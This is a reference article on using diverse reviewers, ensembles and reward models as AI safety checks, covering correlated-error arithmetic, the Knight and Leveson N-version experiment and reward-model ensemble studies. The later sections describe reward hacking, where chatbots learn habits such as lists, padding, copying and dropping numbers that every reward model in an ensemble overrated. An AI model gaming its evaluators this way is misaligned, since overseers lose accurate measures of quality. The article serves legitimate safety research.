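# Diversity of Reviewers and Models as an AI Safety Measure

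## The claim about diverse reviewers, and the arithmetic of shared errors

In AI safety, reviewer diversity means having several dissimilar reviewers, who may be people or AI models, check the same system or the same piece of its output. They might search a program for security flaws, judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous, or advise a company on whether to release a new model. The hope is that they will make different mistakes, so that one notices what another overlooks.

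The claim comes in two forms. The first is about ensembles, in which several models receive the same task and a fixed rule combines their outputs. Each model's training determines its prior, which is what it tends to assume before it sees the case. On this view, an ensemble should fail less often than its members do if they come from several model families, which are groups of models that share a developer or a base model. The second form is about mixed councils, which are groups of reviewers from different disciplines, backgrounds or model families who judge one system or decision. A lawyer, a physician and a security engineer also have priors, which come from their education, so each should spot problems that the other two would not think to look for.

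A strong version of the ensemble claim appears in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), which announced a paper in PNAS Nexus. The researchers argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI will behave well, and they propose an ecosystem of systems with different goals that keep one another in check. The preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), states that the probability of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five agents did so with probability 10%, independently of the rest, all five would do so once in 100,000 cases. But the argument assumes this independence, and it also assumes that the agents have unrelated objectives. The experiments tracked how far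 a human or a hostile model could shift the opinions of commercial and open models in debates on provocative ethical questions, which doesn't show whether the models would fail independently. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes a related case from the history of science, but adds that diverse agents must also work together well.

Mixed councils have official backing in the United States. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that a team diverse in demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and background inform decisions about AI risk. The stated reason is that such a team shares ideas and assumptions more openly, which creates chances to identify problems. The text is under revision, and a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF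 1.0)* (2023) states that the White House asked in July 2025 for references to diversity, equity and inclusion to be removed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a more specific design, a five-member body that would judge AI companies' answers about who can stop a system. Its members would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that deploys AI.

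The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, accepts that redundancy helps when reviewers differ, but questions whether models with different names differ enough in practice. The institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns of "monoculture collapse", in which AI agents with similar training share a blind spot and all approve the same error. An operator then mistakes the reviewers' confident agreement for confirmation.

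### Condorcet's theorem and its two conditions

The classic argument for asking many judges instead of one is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists two conditions. Competence requires that each voter have the same probability of being right, above one half. Independence requires that whether one voter is right carry no information about whether another is. When both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises with every two voters added and approaches certainty as the group grows.

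If M voters, M being odd, are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(M,k)·p^k·(1−p)^(M−k) over every k larger than M/2, where C(M,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters from M. With p = 0.6, this chance is 64.8% for three voters, 68.3% for five, and about 98% for 101. Each vote is like a toss of a coin slightly biased towards the right answer, so the right answer is more likely to win when there are more votes. When p is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

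Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes can still be correlated because of shared causes, such as a misleading witness, a textbook or a noisy room. Language models share many such causes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public text, adapt common base models and evaluate against common test suites, and concludes that different vendor labels are weak evidence that models are independent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) argues that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority vote, and that anyone who bases an AI safety claim on voting therefore has to measure the correlation.

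One small case shows how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of a majority vote. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to identify types of speaker in recordings of city council meetings. All three ran on the same model with different inputs, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 94.3% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point above the best classifier alone.

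Holding the common causes fixed may make votes independent, but it doesn't rescue the theorem. Among cases with the same evidence and the same distractions, some have misleading evidence, and there the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails. For example, reviewers who all see the same forged document will mostly accept it, even if there are a thousand of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats this as a basic tension between independence and competence, and gives a weaker theorem that avoids it. If voters are competent in most circumstances but not all, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that the circumstances are neutral.

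### How often two reviewers miss the same thing

For safety work the quantity of interest is often narrower than overall accuracy: of the items that really contain a fault, how many get past both reviewers? Call these shared misses. Let p1 and p2 be the rates at which the two reviewers miss faults, and let ρ be their error correlation, which measures how far they err on the same items, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always together). Then

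shared-miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

If each reviewer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the product of their scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the probability that both miss. This average equals p1·p2 plus the covariance of the scores, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, each of the form √(p(1−p)). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity for pairs of language models that both accept a false claim. The probability that both err is called "double-fault" in the older literature on classifiers.

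If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, 4.6% do. Each further tenth of correlation adds 0.9 points, until at ρ = 1 the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed. An independent second reviewer catches 90% of what the first one missed, while one correlated at 0.4 catches 54%. The correlated reviewer is still worthwhile, but more than four times as many faults get through as multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

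The shared-miss rate also depends on how often each reviewer misses faults, which advocates of diversity sometimes neglect. If a team replaces the second reviewer with a more unusual one whose correlation with the first is only 0.2, but who misses 25% of faults, the shared-miss rate rises from 4.6% to 5.1%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar among 15 openly available models. Pairing models across families instead of within them lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one method of reading the models' verdicts, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Because the shared-miss rate can never exceed the better reviewer's miss rate, a more accurate partner guarantees a ceiling that a merely more unusual one does not.

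Equal miss rates don't show whether reviewers miss the same errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six AI reviewing systems found. Correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For two of the strongest systems, the correlation was 0.27 overall but about 0.04, or practically zero, on errors in citations and numbers. A pair's overall correlation can therefore hide a kind of error on which the two systems complement each other very well.

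With three or more reviewers, the pairwise figures do not determine the share of faults that all of them miss (the all-miss rate) without an assumption about the source of the correlation. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow one from reliability engineering. They assume that with some probability a component the reviewers share, such as the base model, makes them all miss a fault together, and that otherwise each misses independently. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is ρ = 0.4, their model puts the common failure at about 4.3% of faults. Two reviewers then let 4.6% through and three let 4.3% through, and adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the all-miss rate below the common-failure rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that removing every shared component need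 not bring the correlation to zero, because reviewers with nothing in common still miss the same hard cases.

### Three ways of combining reviewers

What a group catches also depends on how it combines its reviewers' verdicts. Under majority vote, the group flags an item when more than half of the reviewers object, while under the any-objection rule, one objection is enough. The any-objection rule leads to more false alarms, which are flags on acceptable items. The table assumes three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faulty items and raise a false alarm on 5% of acceptable ones.

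| Rule | Faulty items missed | Acceptable items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 5% |
| Majority vote of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any objection among three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

The 14.3% is 1 − 0.95³, the chance that at least one of three reviewers objects to a sound item. How much that matters depends on how rare faults are. Among 10,000 items of which 100 are faulty, the any-objection rule catches nearly all 100 and majority vote catches about 97, but the any-objection rule also gives the group roughly 1,340 more false alarms to look into. That may be worthwhile where a miss could mean a catastrophe, but it would probably be unworkable for a filter on everyday chatbot traffic.

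Correlation between reviewers' errors affects both missed faults and false alarms. When reviewers miss the same faults, the any-objection rule loses much of its benefit. When they raise false alarms on the same items, the rule flags fewer acceptable items. Two reviewers who each have a 5% false-alarm rate together flag 9.8% of acceptable items if their false alarms are independent, and 7.9% if the correlation is 0.4. The rule would therefore work best with reviewers who agree on which items are acceptable but miss different faults.

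When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, the scores can be averaged. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, splits each judge's error into noise, which varies from one judgment to the next, and bias, which stays with the judge and may be partly shared across the panel. Averaging k judges leaves a fraction ρ + (1−ρ)/k of the variance in their biases, where ρ is here the correlation between those biases. If twelve judges have such similar training that ρ = 0.9, averaging them reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, a figure known as the effective number of votes. The standard deviation of their noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel's scores therefore become steadier but hardly less biased, and people tend to mistake steadiness for accuracy.

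Correlated errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be, however many judges take part. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. They measured the correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes, which is usually higher than the correlation between errors. It averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. By their formula, at that correlation, a majority vote among infinitely many judges who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

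Li and Hai also asked how many approvals a committee should require. The more harmful a wrong approval is relative to a wrong rejection, the more approvals the rule should require. Simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by the relative harm of the two mistakes, while assuming that errors were independent, cut the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlations cut it further to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the harms, which doesn't require a measure of diversity.

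For 98.4% of the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the majority vote's shortfall to correlated errors, though the votes of weaker models probably contributed. An any-objection rule, under which a lone objection can send an item to a human for a second look, could not recover the 98.4% either, because a lone correct answer among 15 looks the same as a lone wrong one.

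### Five kinds of failure

Whether another reviewer helps depends on where an error comes from. This reference's own grouping has five types of error: random slips, mistakes typical of one model family or profession, mistakes everyone shares, omissions from lack of expertise, and errors produced by discussion.

A random slip is an error that the same reviewer would usually avoid on a second attempt. For example, a tired reader might skip a line, or a language model, which chooses its words partly by chance, might happen to choose words that lead to a wrong answer. Having the same reviewer repeat the review corrects slips, so diverse reviewers aren't needed for that purpose. Slips seem to have been rare, however, among the judges that Li and Hai tested. When they ran one model several times, its votes were nearly identical (the median correlation was 1.00), and taking the majority vote of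 three runs reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

Repeating a review doesn't correct mistakes typical of one model family or profession, and it can make them look more certain. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes how, when a model's answers concentrate on one wrong answer, taking more samples and voting entrenches it. A reviewer with a different prior can help with such mistakes, and this is where the evidence for ensembles is strongest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which majority voting over three versions of AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites work in which combining different models brought less than half the reliability gain expected if their errors were independent.

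If every reviewer makes the same mistake, no rule for combining their judgments will remove it. Shared mistakes can come from common training data, the difficulty of a case, or a flawed standard that all the reviewers apply. For example, an ensemble that checks a program against a faulty specification will approve code that faithfully implements the fault. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error common to all judges from their scores alone, because it shifts the average without causing any disagreement. Finding one requires outside evidence, such as a test case with a known answer.

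When reviewers all miss a problem because they lack the same expertise, it looks like a shared error until someone with that expertise joins them. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that general-purpose models overlook psychological harm in chatbot conversations because their training for helpfulness gives them all the same blind spot, and it offers a judge model with a psychologist's corrections instead. The argument promotes the developers' own tool, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is the main reason to want a mixed council. Whether the specialist helps then depends on how the council combines its verdicts. Suppose four of five reviewers never notice a certain kind of harm and the fifth, a specialist, misses it 10% of the time. A majority vote would miss every case, while the any-objection rule would miss 10%.

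Discussion can produce errors after reviewers have formed their views. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that judges who exchange reasons on a contested case may converge on an incorrect judgment. In its report on systems of several AI agents, Gradient Institute (2025) calls this hazard "conformity bias" and lists it separately from monoculture collapse. The summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources likewise separates "groupthink dynamics" from "shared blind spots". The distinction matters because a group that starts out diverse can lose its diversity through discussion. Discussion also has a benefit, since in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account members who pool their sources each have more to base a judgment on, even as their judgments grow more alike. A council can keep some of the benefits of both diversity and discussion if every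 member writes down a verdict before the discussion starts.

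## Twenty-seven programs for one specification: the Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on every input, and a voting routine accepts the output that most of them produce. The teams do not confer, so they cannot spread errors through discussion. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s by analogy with hardware, where engineers install spare components in case one wears out. A copy of a program would repeat the programmer's mistakes, so the method calls for different programs.

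The hope is that different teams will make different mistakes. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe how people concluded from this that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that customers might even buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Some critical systems already used two programs. On the Airbus A310, the system that moved the slats and flaps disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed by too much. Swedish State Railways turned signals around Gothenburg red whenever two programs gave different results, which is an any-objection rule.

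### A million simulated radar readings

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a version of the program in Pascal. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 14 were studying for a bachelor's degree, eight for a master's and four for a doctorate. Most had worked with computers for only a few months. They were told not to discuss the project with one another but could consult any reference book.

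The program was part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

A program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment. Each program was given a different set so that the screening would not remove the mistakes that many students shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. They estimated that a million such unusual radar events correspond to about twenty years of operation.

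The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the other 119.

Knight and Leveson tested whether chance could explain this by calculating how often it would happen if the versions failed independently. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails is P₀ = (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀·pᵢ/(1−pᵢ) over all versions. Two or more therefore fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 of the million inputs, about a tenth of the number observed. The observed number exceeded the expected number by 100.51 standard deviations, when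 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Programs written by students at different universities still failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all of them. Versions 3 and 20 failed together 325 times, when independent failures would have coincided about twice, although their error correlation was only about 0.22. When failures are this rare, even a modest correlation adds far more to the joint failure rate than the product of the two individual rates does.

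One shared fault was in checking whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by calculating the angle at one of the points. The three are in line if the angle is 0°, with the other two points on the same side, or 180°, with one on each side. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a weak understanding of geometry rather than to the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. The fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

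However, programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a program rounds its numbers. This mistake made programs fail on the same input only eight times.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest one possible explanation, that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than misconceptions that programmers share. If so, testing improves each program but leaves behind the faults that a second program is least likely to correct.

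### Why programs written separately fail together

A year before the experiment appeared in a journal, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown that separate teams don't guarantee independent failures. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. In effect, θ(x) is the difficulty of that input. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

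P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any other case, two programs fail together more often than p², even if their authors have never met and share no textbook. Knight and Leveson's students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits this explanation.

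Suppose a program receives only two inputs, equally often. On the easy one, 1% of programs fail, and on the hard one 19% do, so the average failure rate is 10%. Two programs both fail 0.01% of the time on the easy input and 3.61% of the time on the hard one, which averages 1.81%. If failures were independent, they would both fail 1% of the time. The extra 0.81 percentage points are the variance of the difficulty. A majority vote of three such programs fails 4.7% of the time, which is less than half as often as one program but well above the 2.8% that independence predicts.

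The gap grows with the number of versions. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they assumed a plausible pattern in which no program fails on 99% of inputs and one in ten fails on the hardest. With this pattern, a majority vote among five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas the calculated reduction would be more than a hundred thousandfold if versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five under independence. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to fail on it, as Condorcet's theorem implies.

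All of this assumes that the teams choose their methods freely. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a project requires them to use different ones, an arrangement known as forced diversity. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB, and

P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion from a model of redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. The table adds a method B to the example, with the difficulty of the two inputs swapped.

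| Chance of failure | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, method A | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| One program, method B | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Both of two programs, method A | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
| Both of two programs, one by each method | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

In practice, it is hard to find methods with opposite weaknesses. A different programming language probably wouldn't have helped the students who forgot the 180° case, since they would have left it out in any language. But a program that checks whether the triangle formed by the three points has zero area doesn't calculate an angle, so there is no second case to forget. It might still fail on other inputs, which is fine for forced diversity as long as the angle-based programs don't fail on the same ones.

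### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis, by then a professor at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics mainly complained that the students had followed a "casual programming process", and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered service. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The average was 27% in a UCLA study of 18 programs, though its 100 inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Joseph also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson replied that these tests only decided which programs entered the experiment,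 after the students had done their own testing. They added that nobody had shown that more testing removes shared faults. People who write tests may well overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Avizienis and Lyu also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. But a voting routine compares outputs, not faults, and some of the students' programs had failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated. Knight and Leveson noted that the published UCLA papers did not test whether failures were independent. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification left less room for diversity than their own because it prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results.

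Joseph also questioned what counts as failure. If two of three versions are wrong in different ways, the voting routine finds no majority and gives no wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when it should. Who is right depends on the application, since a railway can stop its trains when programs disagree but an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

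Knight and Leveson had the better case on the narrow question of independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a NASA experiment in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs from one specification. The researchers, who included Kelly, also found that failures were not independent. The critics had a fairer point about scale, because experiments on programs of a few hundred lines cannot establish how large commercial systems behave. Knight and Leveson had themselves written that their result might not extend to other programs.

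### What voting still gains

Majority voting can be useful even when failures are not independent. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. The average group of three failed on about 40, according to Knight and Leveson's reply. The programs' individual failure rates imply that the average group would have failed on about one if failures had been independent. In the NASA experiment, voting among three versions cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

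It is less clear whether this justifies the cost. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used the method. They also found too little public data to tell whether spending the same money in other ways would have bought more reliability. Boeing decided against different software versions for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

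Testing also cannot show that several versions are reliable enough for the most critical uses. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system averages 10,000 hours between failures, testers must run it for about 46,000 hours without a failure. At that ratio, demonstrating an average of a billion hours would take more than 500,000 years. Proof that the versions fail independently would avoid this problem, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either.

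AI has since made additional versions easier to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Changing the language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

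Majority voting in groups of three programs cut average failures by about two thirds, but much of that gain seems to have come from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups failed 419 times, because two of their three members shared a mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with 12 language models and 224 programming-contest problems, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Among programs that passed a basic check, reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while single-model groups achieved about a quarter. Asking for the code in different ways made little difference. Failures coincided more on edge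 cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, so difficulty probably explains some of language models' shared errors.

The single-model groups were still more reliable, at 94% against 91% when each group had five programs. Stronger models had more programs pass the basic check, so they probably supplied a larger share of the single-model groups. If so, the programs' quality mattered more than their diversity.

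### From programs to neural networks

Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples, so engineers who want several versions can vary the network's design instead of the programming team. Filipiuk and Singh tried this at the chipmaker NVIDIA in *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (2022), using image classifiers, which self-driving cars use to recognise objects. They took two networks of each of three designs and averaged the outputs of the networks in pairs. The designs included the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of an image, and the vision transformer, which compares patches from all over the image.

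The best results came from pairing a convolutional network with a vision transformer. One convolutional network gained more from being paired with a transformer than with a larger convolutional network, even though the larger network was more accurate on its own. Mixed pairs also did better on images that the researchers had artificially degraded. The two designs have partly different weaknesses. Filipiuk and Singh cite earlier work in which transformers did much better than convolutional networks on one kind of blur but worse when the contrast was altered. Forced diversity depends on differences like these. But all six networks had learned from the same images, so mislabelled or missing examples could still have caused errors in all of them.

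## Reward-model ensembles with different training starts

Two neural networks with the same design and training data can still differ, because training starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots, and researchers have tested whether changing the seed makes these models different enough for a useful ensemble.

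A reward model is a language model that scores the answers of another model, such as a chatbot. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. They then adjust the reward model so that preferred answers score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A)−r(B))), where r is the score. A lead of one point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Developers then train the chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model, since people could not rate every answer the chatbot produces in training. In a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, the chatbot is left unchanged. It writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

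Reward hacking occurs when this process produces answers that score well but are bad. Typically the score rises throughout training, while the real quality of the answers rises at first and then falls. Developers limit the damage with a drift penalty, which lowers the score as the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour.

Shared errors are more dangerous here than in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where the inputs were random. Training and best-of-n sampling both select for high scores, so they tend to pick answers that a reward model overrates, even if these are rare. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives an upper limit on this overrating. If errors are not prone to extremes, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v·ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. This excludes any bias that applies equally to all answers to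 the prompt. Going from 32 answers to 12,500 raises the limit by 65%. Adding reward models lowers v, but not below the variance of the error they share.

### What to do when the scores differ

An answer that exploits a quirk of one reward model should get a high score from that model and ordinary scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. The first takes the mean. The second takes the lowest score, so a bad answer succeeds only if every model overrates it. The third penalizes disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean.

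Suppose three reward models score three answers. Answer A is good. Answer B is bad, but one model greatly overrates it. Answer C is also bad, and all three models overrate it. Each answer's penalty is half the variance of its three scores.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| B: fools one model | 3, 4, 14 | 7 | 3 | −5.3 |
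| C: fools all three | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

The mean ranks B above A, while the other two rules rank A above B. But all three rules put C first, and the models disagree no more about C than about A.

### The same pretrained model, fine-tuned five times

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it for a task such as scoring answers. Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so the ensemble that requires the least compute consists of several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

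Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that had the same training data and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In place of human judgment, they used a much larger reward model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labelled the training data and later measured the real quality of the chosen answers. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree on about that share of comparisons.

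In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and penalty rules showed no reward hacking in these tests, but the mean rule did when labels were noisy. When the researchers trained the chatbot instead, the minimum and penalty rules reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Adding a small drift penalty stopped it without visibly lowering quality. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

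These results may overstate the benefit of ensembles, since the reversed labels followed no pattern that all five models could learn. The published samples also show that the minimum rule did not prevent every factual error. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a chatbot trained on a single reward model repeated many times that the airport was a major hub. The chatbot trained with the minimum rule avoided the repetition but said the airport was about 43 miles away, roughly three times the true distance.

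### Five separate pretrainings

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether reward models would differ more if they were pretrained separately as well. The Google researchers pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with three billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed, which set their starting values and determined which sample of the same text collection they were trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned each version with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did not.

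The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. The largest ones predicted human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. They often disagreed when they had to pick the best of many answers. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and 40% of the time if they did not.

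Models with the same pretraining also shared more mistakes. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Models with the same pretraining scored the choice 1.96 points higher, and models with a different pretraining scored it 1.68 points higher. Checking the choice with a model that had the same pretraining would therefore have hidden about half of the apparent overrating.

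The table shows how often best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models and the mean rule selected an answer better than the chatbot's ordinary one. A still larger reward model judged which answer was better.

| Selected by | Reddit summaries (best of 64) | Assistant's replies (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
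| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Using different pretraining seeds more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble for summaries, but for the assistant's replies, most of the benefit came from using five models instead of one. In a second evaluation, by a language model that had not seen the preference data, both kinds of ensemble also beat single models, but the difference between the two kinds was significant only for summaries.

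A larger model can be an alternative to an ensemble. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each scored 85.0% together on summaries, practically the same as a single model of three billion parameters. On the assistant's replies, the five smaller models did slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%. The two options are similar in total size, so diversity was competitive with scale here but not clearly better.

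The choice of combining rule mattered less than Coste and colleagues' results suggest. For summaries, the largest separately pretrained models scored 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with a penalty for disagreement and 88.3% with the minimum. The penalty and the minimum, the more cautious rules, did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest models. This may be because caution helps most when individual models are unreliable, as they also were when Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels.

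### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained chatbots on the ensembles' scores and looked for unwanted habits. They found five that even the separately pretrained ensembles failed to prevent:

- The assistant wrote about half of its replies as lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of replies were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies.
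- Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- When the reward models scored whether a news summary was consistent with its article, summaries became very short.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers.

The last two habits are easy to explain, since a summary that says less can contain fewer errors. All five reward models applied the same incomplete standard, so their scores would be expected to agree. Summaries grew longer in one task and shorter in the other, which suggests that the habits came from each task's data and goal. The ensemble members shared both, and a new pretraining seed does not change them.

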